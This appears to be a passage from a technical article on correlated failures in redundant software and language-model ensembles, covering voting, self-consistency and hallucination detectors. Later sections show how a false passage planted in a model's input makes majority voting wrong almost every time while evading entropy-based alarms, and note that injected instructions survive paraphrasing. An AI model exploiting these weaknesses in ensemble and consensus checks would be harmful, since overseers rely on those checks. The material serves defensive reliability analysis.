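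The mistake caused failures on 419 of the million inputs, so a program that contained it had about a 92% chance of passing 200 random acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Some smaller ones came from an ambiguity about angles, but the question about circles has one right answer, and the agents used the same incorrect shortcut to answer it.

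Using different languages and different agents did little to prevent shared failures. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Codex was the exception among the agents, as none of its 11 admitted programs failed.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, mainly because voting in threes cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from removing the failures of one bad program, which longer testing could also have done. That program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures, and any two sound versions can outvote it. Without it, the other 47 versions average 173 failures each, and voting in threes would reduce this only to about 130.

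Almost all the failures that remain after voting come from the circle mistake. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 contain at least two of these versions, so their majority answer is wrong on all 419 inputs. These are the worst groups, and they fail as often as a single version with the mistake. Still, 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions, which is a modest gain for three times the computing.

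The experiment covers only one specification, and each agent wrote each program once. A much larger study from July 2026 is *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, in five languages and with three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and took a vote among the rest.

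On average, a single program had a 0.88 chance of passing every test for its problem. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with what voting would have gained if the same programs had failed independently. Voting achieved 43% of that gain with three programs and 44% with five. When all the programs came from one model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%.

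Using different models helped much more than using different languages, and rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Even so, the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, while the better of the two scored 0.98 alone. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest inputs a problem allows. The models were mostly small or already dated. The newest ones may behave differently and would probably make fewer mistakes, but the 2026 repetition used newer models, and they still shared the mistakes they made.

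### Why separate work doesn't produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee published the mathematical explanation before the 1986 paper, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. For each input x, the difficulty θ(x) is the share of those programs that get x wrong, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on x.

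Suppose two teams work without contact, so that their programs are two independent draws from this population. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). The failures are independent for that input, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the overall probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)² across all inputs, written E[θ²].

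Let m be the average difficulty, which is also the average failure rate of a single program. The variance of the difficulty is the average squared distance from m:

Var(θ) = E[(θ − m)²] = E[θ²] − 2m·E[θ] + m² = E[θ²] − m².

Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = m² + Var(θ).

The first term, m², is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Real problems have both easy and hard inputs, so even programs written by completely separate teams will tend to fail on the same inputs.

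For example, suppose that 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and that no program fails on the rest. The average difficulty is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is a hundred times higher. Nearly all of it, 0.002475, comes from the variance in difficulty.

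In the same example, the second program has a 0.5% chance of failing before we know whether the first has failed. If the first fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second program's chance of failing rises to 50%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult, even if the two teams never communicated.

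The model fits the 2026 results well. The circle mistake gave 419 inputs a difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375. With p = 0.375, the voting formula 3p² − 2p³ gives 0.316, so a random group of three should fail on about 133 of these inputs (0.316 × 419). The measured mean was 131.

Voting can still be worthwhile when difficulty varies. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs have zero difficulty and none is above 0.10. Five versions then fail about a hundred times less often than one. If the versions failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000, and five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, instead of the 17 actually needed. If some inputs have a difficulty above 0.5, extra versions eventually stop helping, because they make a wrong majority more likely on those inputs. In another example, seven versions do better than any larger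 number.

All these results are averages over the programs that teams might write, so a particular set of three may be better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single versions. They conclude that an engineer has to measure the reliability of the voted system as a whole, which can take many tests. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an engineer needs about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a limit of once in 10,000 requires ten times as many. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates aviation demands.

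### Making the methods differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws from the same population of programs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller relaxed this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If one team has to use method A and the other method B, there are two difficulties for each input, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). The chance that both programs fail on x is their product, and averaging over all inputs gives

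P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance, and unlike a variance it can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the earlier example, suppose that method B also has a difficulty of 0.5 on 1% of inputs, but on a different 1%. Each program still fails 0.5% of the time, but the two never fail together, whereas programs that failed independently sometimes would. If half of the hard inputs are the same for both methods, the chance that both programs fail is 0.005 × 0.25 = 0.00125, half of what it was when all of them were the same.

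So deliberate differences between programs can prevent some shared mistakes that writing them separately doesn't, provided that the differences change which inputs are hard. Using a different programming language doesn't necessarily do this. The circle shortcut, for example, is a mistake in geometry that a programmer can make as easily in Pascal as in Rust. Using different models helped in the July study because their mistakes differed somewhat, but the models still had many mistakes in common.

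A more promising approach is to solve the problem using different information, as when a check based on airspeed exposes a frozen angle-of-attack sensor. Littlewood and colleagues call this functional diversity. A second version of the missile program might search for a centre that lies close enough to all three points instead of using the circle formula. That would remove this shared mistake, but the designer would have to suspect the mistake first or choose the other method by luck.

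### When an attacker chooses the input

The probabilities so far apply only to the ordinary mix of inputs. An attacker can submit a hard input every time, so the system's safety against attack depends on the hardest input the attacker can find and deliver, and hardly at all on the average difficulty.

In the example with difficulty 0.5 on 1% of inputs, a single program fails on 0.5% of ordinary inputs. If an attacker sends one of the hard inputs, the chance is 50%, a hundred times higher. A three-way vote fails with probability

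3(0.5)² − 2(0.5)³ = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5,

so voting gains nothing. Five or seven versions gain nothing either, because with half of all programs wrong on the input, a wrong majority is as likely as a right one. Above 0.5, voting helps the attacker:

| Difficulty of the chosen input | 1 version | 3 versions | 5 versions | 7 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 22% | 16% | 13% |
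| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

Each figure is the chance that the majority gets the input wrong. The figures apply to an attacker who knows which inputs are hard but not which versions the defender is running. The same definition of difficulty applies to language models that answer questions instead of writing programs, and these models also make many of the same errors as one another.

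An attacker who can test the actual system has an easier task, because one input that defeats the vote is enough. Among the 2026 groups that contained the circle mistake twice, random inputs would reveal a failure after about 2,400 attempts on average, and Ron and colleagues ran a million. An attacker who guessed that programmers take this shortcut would need far fewer than 2,400.

The defender can do better by raising an alarm at any disagreement instead of accepting the majority answer. At difficulty 0.5, all three versions are wrong only 12.5% of the time, and each additional version halves that chance. Joseph distinguishes between a wrong output and no output. The alarm makes wrong outputs less likely, but it lets an attacker stop the system at will by sending inputs on which the versions disagree. At difficulty 0.9, all three versions are still wrong 73% of the time. If the answer is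 yes or no, their wrong answers must match, so the system raises no alarm.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that probability remains the right tool against attackers and that some basic results from reliability carry over. The result about deliberately different methods carries over, but stopping an attacker who searches for weaknesses requires that no reachable input be hard for both methods. Negative covariance is not enough, because it means only that the two methods rarely fail together on average. Suppose no input is hard for both except one in a million, on which each method has a difficulty of 0.9. That input adds less than one in a million to the average rate of joint failure, and random testing would probably miss it for a long time, but an attacker who finds it defeats both programs 81% of the time.

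## Dozens of language models answering the same questions

Language models can also be the channels, with several answering the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how much this can help, using 67 models from 21 providers. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as much smaller ones.

Nobody tampered with the questions in this study or in the others described here, so the results show which weaknesses models share on ordinary inputs, not how often an attack would succeed.

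### Questions that every model gets wrong

The all-wrong rate, w, is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Some methods return one of the models' own answers, such as a majority vote or a router, a program that chooses which model should answer each question. These methods also get those questions wrong, so their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − w. Reaching that limit would take a perfect router, one that picks a correct model whenever there is one. The limit does not apply to a method that writes a new answer from the models' drafts or checks the drafts with its own calculation.

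All 67 models answered 330 of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. The best single model solved about 276. Of the 54 it missed, at least one other model solved 37, and none solved the other 17. So w, the share of problems that every model missed, was 17/330, or 0.052, and no vote or router could have scored above 0.948. If the models had failed independently, there would almost certainly have been no problem that all 67 missed, even if each model were wrong half the time.

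The rate is based on only 17 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.030 to 0.081. Some of the 17 may also be grading errors. Chen graded the answers automatically, and an earlier version of the grader had badly misjudged models that gave long answers. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. The best model's score of 0.836 is oddly low, since Chen elsewhere groups this test with those that leading models have nearly mastered. Chen left out "thinking" variants, which reason at length before they answer, and w would fall if one of them solved any of the 17.

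The 37 problems that only other models solved are hard to recover too, because the router has to pick the right model for each one. Chen tried four routers with 15 models on an easier mix of questions. The most successful router closed 9% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Another router, the language model GPT-5-mini, received each question with a summary of every model's strengths and chose the best overall model every time.

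The format of the questions matters a great deal because lucky guesses by weak models can keep w at zero when the questions are multiple-choice. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 such questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. If all 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that they would all miss a given question is about three in ten million.

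Chen then removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words, and a panel of five models graded the answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, so w was 0.127. Part of the increase may come from the smaller pool, since 18 models are more likely to fail together than 52. The result also depends on how strict the panel is, with w ranging from 0.038 if one grader's approval is enough to 0.241 if all five must approve. In a test of 63 hard programming problems, where a computer ran the answers, 18 models all failed on 5 problems.

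### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Researchers usually describe shared failure with the correlation between the errors of each pair of models, which is zero if the two fail together exactly as often as independent models would. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations among all 67 language models and used it to predict w on MATH-500. The prediction was 0.023, less than half the measured 0.052.

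Three models are enough to show why pairwise correlations do not determine w. Suppose that models A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions and that each is wrong half the time. Suppose also that any two of them are wrong together on a quarter of the questions. Independent models would do the same (½ × ½ = ¼), so every pairwise correlation is zero. The errors can still fall in different ways, and the first and last columns here come from Chen's proof:

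| Share of questions on which | Never all wrong | Independent | Often all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| no model is wrong | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| exactly one is wrong | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| exactly two are wrong | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| all three are wrong (w) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| the majority is wrong | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In the "never all wrong" column, A and B are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, A and C on another quarter, and B and C on a third quarter. Each model belongs to two of these pairs, so it is wrong on half the questions. In the "often all wrong" column, each model is wrong alone on one quarter of the questions, and all three are wrong on the remaining quarter. The models' error rates and pairwise correlations alone cannot distinguish the three columns, although w is 0 in one, 1/8 in another and 1/4 in the last.

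The bottom row shows that a low w doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote. The three models there never all fail on the same question, yet their majority vote is the worst, with wrong answers to three quarters of the questions. But for a system that raises an alarm whenever yes-or-no answers disagree, w is exactly the share of questions on which an error goes unnoticed.

Chen's explanation for the gap on MATH-500 is that some questions defeat every model at once. Suppose this is true of a share s of the questions, and that on the rest each model is wrong independently with probability a. With m models,

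w = s + (1 − s)aᵐ.

This has the same form as the β model of shared hardware failures, so w levels off at s as more models are added. Chen's prediction had no such floor and would keep falling. A simpler version of Chen's prediction matched the data for pairs of models but was too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67.

To find w, an engineer therefore has to count the questions that every model misses on a test set with known answers.

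### Choosing the same wrong answer

Even when a question has more than one wrong answer, models often choose the same one. If they chose different ones, the disagreement would at least signal an error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For another 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

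*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. If the models had picked among the wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. The random baseline is easy to exceed, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

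In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Majority voting is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average model scored only about 75%. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too harsh. But if models of this accuracy had failed independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors eliminated most of the possible gain.

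There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong. One depended on a document the models had not been given, and another was ambiguous. The rate at which every model is wrong can therefore include mistakes in the test.

### Are models becoming more alike?

Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this:

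similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Independent models score zero. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

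Goel and colleagues analyzed more than 100 models with downloadable weights and found that the more capable a model was, the more it resembled other developers' models of the same capability. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures.

Some of this trend may come from the tests, because the questions that a strong model still misses are more likely to be misleading or to have a mistake in the answer key, and other strong models will miss them too. Stronger models also make fewer errors, so two of them can be wrong together less often even if they share a larger fraction of their errors. But the trend means that a second strong model removes a smaller fraction of the first one's errors.

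### Where the similarity comes from

Eckhardt and Lee's model already predicts some shared failure, because some questions are hard for everyone. Language models also have a lot of their construction in common. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists several things that two models may share:

- Their training text may overlap, since developers collect much of it from the same public sources.
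- They may descend from the same base model, which different companies have trained further.
- Developers may have trained both on the outputs of one stronger model, a process called distillation.
- Developers may have used the same data or tests when training them to be helpful and safe.
- They may run with the same instructions, search sources and tools.

Buying models from different vendors mostly changes the later training and sometimes the base model. The public text usually stays the same.

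A buyer may also be unable to tell how two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer who paid for both models and had them vote would get little more protection against errors than one model provides.

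Ghanem proposes a measure for pairs in which one model checks the other's work. It divides the checker's miss rate on the first model's own mistakes by its miss rate on independently planted mistakes. If the checker misses 30% of the model's own mistakes and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The ratio measures the weakness that matters to the user, but calculating it requires a supply of known mistakes.

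### How much does it help to mix models?

Models built differently are less likely to fail together. In Chen's easier mix of questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. Chen also compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the best model. The votes among different models scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average, and they scored higher in all 60 random splits of the data.

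It was important that the models in a group be similarly accurate. Chen also formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models of unequal quality. On average, a group's vote was less accurate than its best member, by 2 points on the easier questions and 10 on the harder ones, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation sometimes gains so little. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, and they wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

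P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces that chance to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and using models that are wrong 15% of the time reduces it to 6.8%, so a more accurate pair can be safer than a more diverse one.

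In tests on 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity instead of its text. With another type of classifier, joint acceptance was slightly higher across families than within them.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked about each claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, both models are wrong about the same one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the test. The method cannot detect the rest, because when two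 models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent.

Other researchers have tried to predict which models will fail together before testing them on a task. In September 2026, Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts for *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compressed the answers with a file-compression program, separately and in pairs. Two texts that compress much better together than apart have patterns in common. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they repeated the compression on the same answers with their bytes shuffled and compared the results.

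Pairs of models whose answers differed more by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, but the relationship was weak. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and for differences in their answers' meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.216, where zero means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. With a stronger method of comparing meaning, the correlation shrank to about −0.11.

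Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models. Majority votes in the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 in equally accurate groups. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and no majority formed on the remaining questions. Removing one wrong answer in ten is worthwhile for a method that needs no answer key, but the reduction would be far larger if the models failed independently. Tieman and Markou suspect that even models from 20 providers differed little because developers use similar data and methods.

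### When honest models approve a mistake

Shared errors also undermine the counting rules for faulty channels. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes several models voting on whether to let an account write to a part of a computer system that it could previously only read. Each model examines the same evidence and sends one correctly signed vote, and enough of them approve the change, even though it breaks a security boundary. The models are honest in the sense used in fault-tolerance theory, because none is compromised or breaks the voting rules, but enough of them misjudge the change for it to pass.

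The usual count relies on every channel outside the faulty group being correct. With four channels and an approval threshold of three, one compromised channel cannot get a bad change approved by itself. But if two honest channels mistakenly approve the same bad change as the compromised one, it has three votes and passes. In general, if f channels may be compromised and up to e honest ones may approve the same bad change, the threshold must be greater than f + e.

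Raising the threshold to four lets the compromised channel block every good change by refusing to vote. Adding a fifth model that does not share the mistake solves this. With the threshold at four, a bad change gets at most three votes and fails, while the four uncompromised models can approve a good one. If the fifth model is a copy that makes the same mistake, the bad change gets four votes and passes.

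He and Yu prove that no voting rule can guarantee correct decisions from the votes alone. A guarantee also requires information about whether the decision is right, such as a reliable automatic check, independent evidence, or a tested limit on e. Using different models helps only as much as it lowers e. The gain may be small. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

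He and Yu also warn that a limit on e measured on ordinary requests may not hold when an attacker chooses the requests.

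## One model asked the same question many times

Running several models costs more than running one, and weaker models can outvote stronger ones. A simpler arrangement is to ask one model the same question many times. Its answers can differ because a language model picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random according to the probability it assigns to each option. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options. Each run serves as a channel, and all the channels share the same training and input.

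### Taking the most common answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard version, which has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before its answer.
2. Sample many such responses, instead of taking the likeliest word each time and getting only one.
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

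The method works because a mathematics problem can usually be solved in several ways that all give the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Sampling 40 answers per question raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting requires final answers short enough for a program to match. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples gained only two percentage points on a programming test, where correct programs can be written in many ways and so split the vote.

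Voting also makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model picks the right option in 30% of runs and one wrong option in 45%. A single run is right 30% of the time, but the most common answer in a thousand runs is almost never right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this effect for two small models with 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses, though they came on fewer questions.

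### Disagreement as a warning

A system can use the spread of answers to decide whether to trust any of them, instead of returning the most common one. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, samples several extra responses and tests whether they support or contradict each sentence of the main one. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the idea is that a model's responses agree more when it has the relevant knowledge.

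Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured the spread of meanings instead of wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so a count of different strings would exaggerate the disagreement. Their method samples ten answers and has a language model judge whether each answer implies the other, given the question. Answers that imply each other go into one cluster. The semantic entropy of an input x is then

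SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the clusters and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. To estimate it, the method adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to 1. If the provider hides those probabilities, the share of samples in each cluster works about as well.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If all ten have different meanings, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. A language model does the clustering and can make mistakes. In one case it treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers, which caused a false alarm.

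The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while an entropy that ignored meaning averaged 0.691.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning another run might give a different one. They state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

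### Errors that repeat

That exception covers a large share of errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from those that varied. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones, where 0.5 is chance. The repeated errors looked slightly safer than right answers because they have almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary.

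Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many repeated ones. If that trend continues, disagreement between a model's answers will reveal a shrinking fraction of its mistakes. A second model can catch some of the rest. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one.

Later tests gave lower scores than the 2024 results. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on models including two versions of Qwen3, from 2025. On question answering, semantic entropy scored 0.59 for both versions, and the better form of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.63. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.60 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.58. The newer scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the questions differ and *OpenHalDet* drew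 five samples instead of ten. But the newer scores are too low for either method to be the only safeguard.

Part of the decline may come from training models to reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3, whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off without changing the model. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. With reasoning on, the smaller model's rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. The rate rose in all ten such comparisons.

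Reasoning also made errors much rarer, cutting the share of problems on which the model was right in fewer than half of its samples from 37% to 14%. Voting still helped on competition mathematics, where going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. When a reasoning model is wrong, though, its samples are more likely to agree than a non-reasoning model's.

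### What agreement measures

Agreement among samples measures how consistently a model answers the same input. It distinguishes an unstable guess from an answer the model gives nearly every time, but doesn't show whether that answer is true.

For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students collected 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the results on GPQA Diamond, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The students did not record the exact model version, but Ding repeated part of the test with a recorded version and again found high agreement and middling accuracy. In a smaller check with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The answer key may be wrong for some questions, which would inflate these error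 rates.

Still, agreement always correlated with correctness for the GPT-4.1 models, though never strongly. In the smaller check, the correlation was strong for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement can also save money. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. Stopping early is safer than treating agreement as proof, because if the agreed answer is wrong, further sampling would probably have returned it anyway.

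Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling a model repeatedly makes it more truthful. They drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models on four sets of yes-or-no questions, and found no consistent gain. On BoolQ, a test of factual questions, taking the most common answer raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% and another's from 74.8% to 77.0%, but did not change the other three. On 35 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it lowered the accuracy of three of the five. Adding randomness by raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

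Each set had at most 100 questions, too few to rule out a gain of several points. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say sampling works in mathematics because external checks filter out wrong answers, but this is doubtful because Wang and colleagues used no such check. The answer format is a likelier reason for the contrast. In mathematics, wrong answers can be spread over many numbers, so the right one may win with 30% of the vote. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so voting helps only if the model is right in more than half of its runs.

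### A false passage in the input

An attacker can exploit this by changing the input that every run reads. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10% of runs, and adding a web passage that states the wrong answer as fact raises that rate to 80%. The runs are still independent in one sense, because each draws its words separately. But the passage makes every run more likely to be wrong, just as a hard input makes every separately written program more likely to fail in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

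With 11 samples, the majority is wrong if at least six are wrong. If each is wrong with probability p, the chance of this is

Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are wrong. Without the passage, p is 0.1 and the result is 0.0003, or 0.03%. With it, p is 0.8 and the result is 0.988, or about 99%. So voting protects well against the model's ordinary mistakes and makes this attack more reliable, since a single run would have been wrong only 80% of the time.

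The wrong majority also looks convincing. On average, about nine of the 11 samples give the false answer, and in 84% of cases at least eight do. Semantic entropy is no better at exposing the attack:

| Chance that one sample is wrong | Chance that the majority of 11 is wrong | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no false passage) | 0.03% | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.8 (false passage) | 99% | 0.50 |
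| 0.9 | 99.97% | 0.33 |

The entropy is the same whether 90% of the answers are right or 90% are wrong. It is highest when the attack works half the time, so an alarm based on entropy catches those attacks most easily. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the passage in this example would also sound on every clean question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time.

Taking more samples does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same 80%. He and Yu prove that voting copies of one model have the same kind of minimum failure rate as hardware with shared failures. The system fails at least as often as a shared cause makes enough copies approve the same bad decision.

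### Changing the input between runs

A defender can respond by varying the input as well as the random draws. Before each run, a program might paraphrase the text, delete parts of it or add random characters. An answer that changes when only the wording has changed is a sign that something is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their own method by rephrasing the input, as in a cross-examination.

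This works against attacks that depend on exact details. Some of them use strings of odd characters found by automated search, and such a string may stop working when a few characters change. The attack then succeeds in some runs and fails in others, so the vote can reject it or the alarm can flag the disagreement.

Ding's study shows that varying a question's presentation can reveal when a model's consistent answers depend on that presentation. Ding shuffled the four options of 48 science questions and asked them again. GPT-4.1 chose the same option in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 35%. Both models avoided the letter D, whichever option was there. Repeating the questions in their original order would not have revealed this.

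But a plainly worded false claim does not depend on such details. If a passage falsely states that a museum closed in 2019, a good paraphrase will state that it shut its doors in 2019. The paraphrase has to preserve the text's claims so that the model can answer from it, and the program that writes it cannot identify which claims are false. An injected instruction in ordinary language also survives, because a faithful paraphrase of it is still an instruction.

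Deleting whole sentences can do more. If the false claim is in one sentence and the defender deletes a random half of the sentences before each run, the claim will be missing from about half the runs. Suppose the model is wrong 80% of the time with the claim present and 10% of the time without it. The average error rate then falls from 80% to 45%, and the majority of 11 samples is wrong about 37% of the time instead of 99%. But if the attacker repeats the claim in three sentences, at least one copy remains in about seven of every eight runs, and the majority is wrong about 94% of the time. The deletions also remove true sentences, so the runs without the claim may lack the evidence for the right answer. Having the model answer from each web passage separately is a more systematic way to limit how many answers one attacker can affect.

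### A guarantee for small changes

Randomized smoothing turns the same idea into a proof. For images, the method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, above one half, then no change to the picture smaller than

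R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, which is 1.28 for p = 0.9. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the copies could have come from either version.

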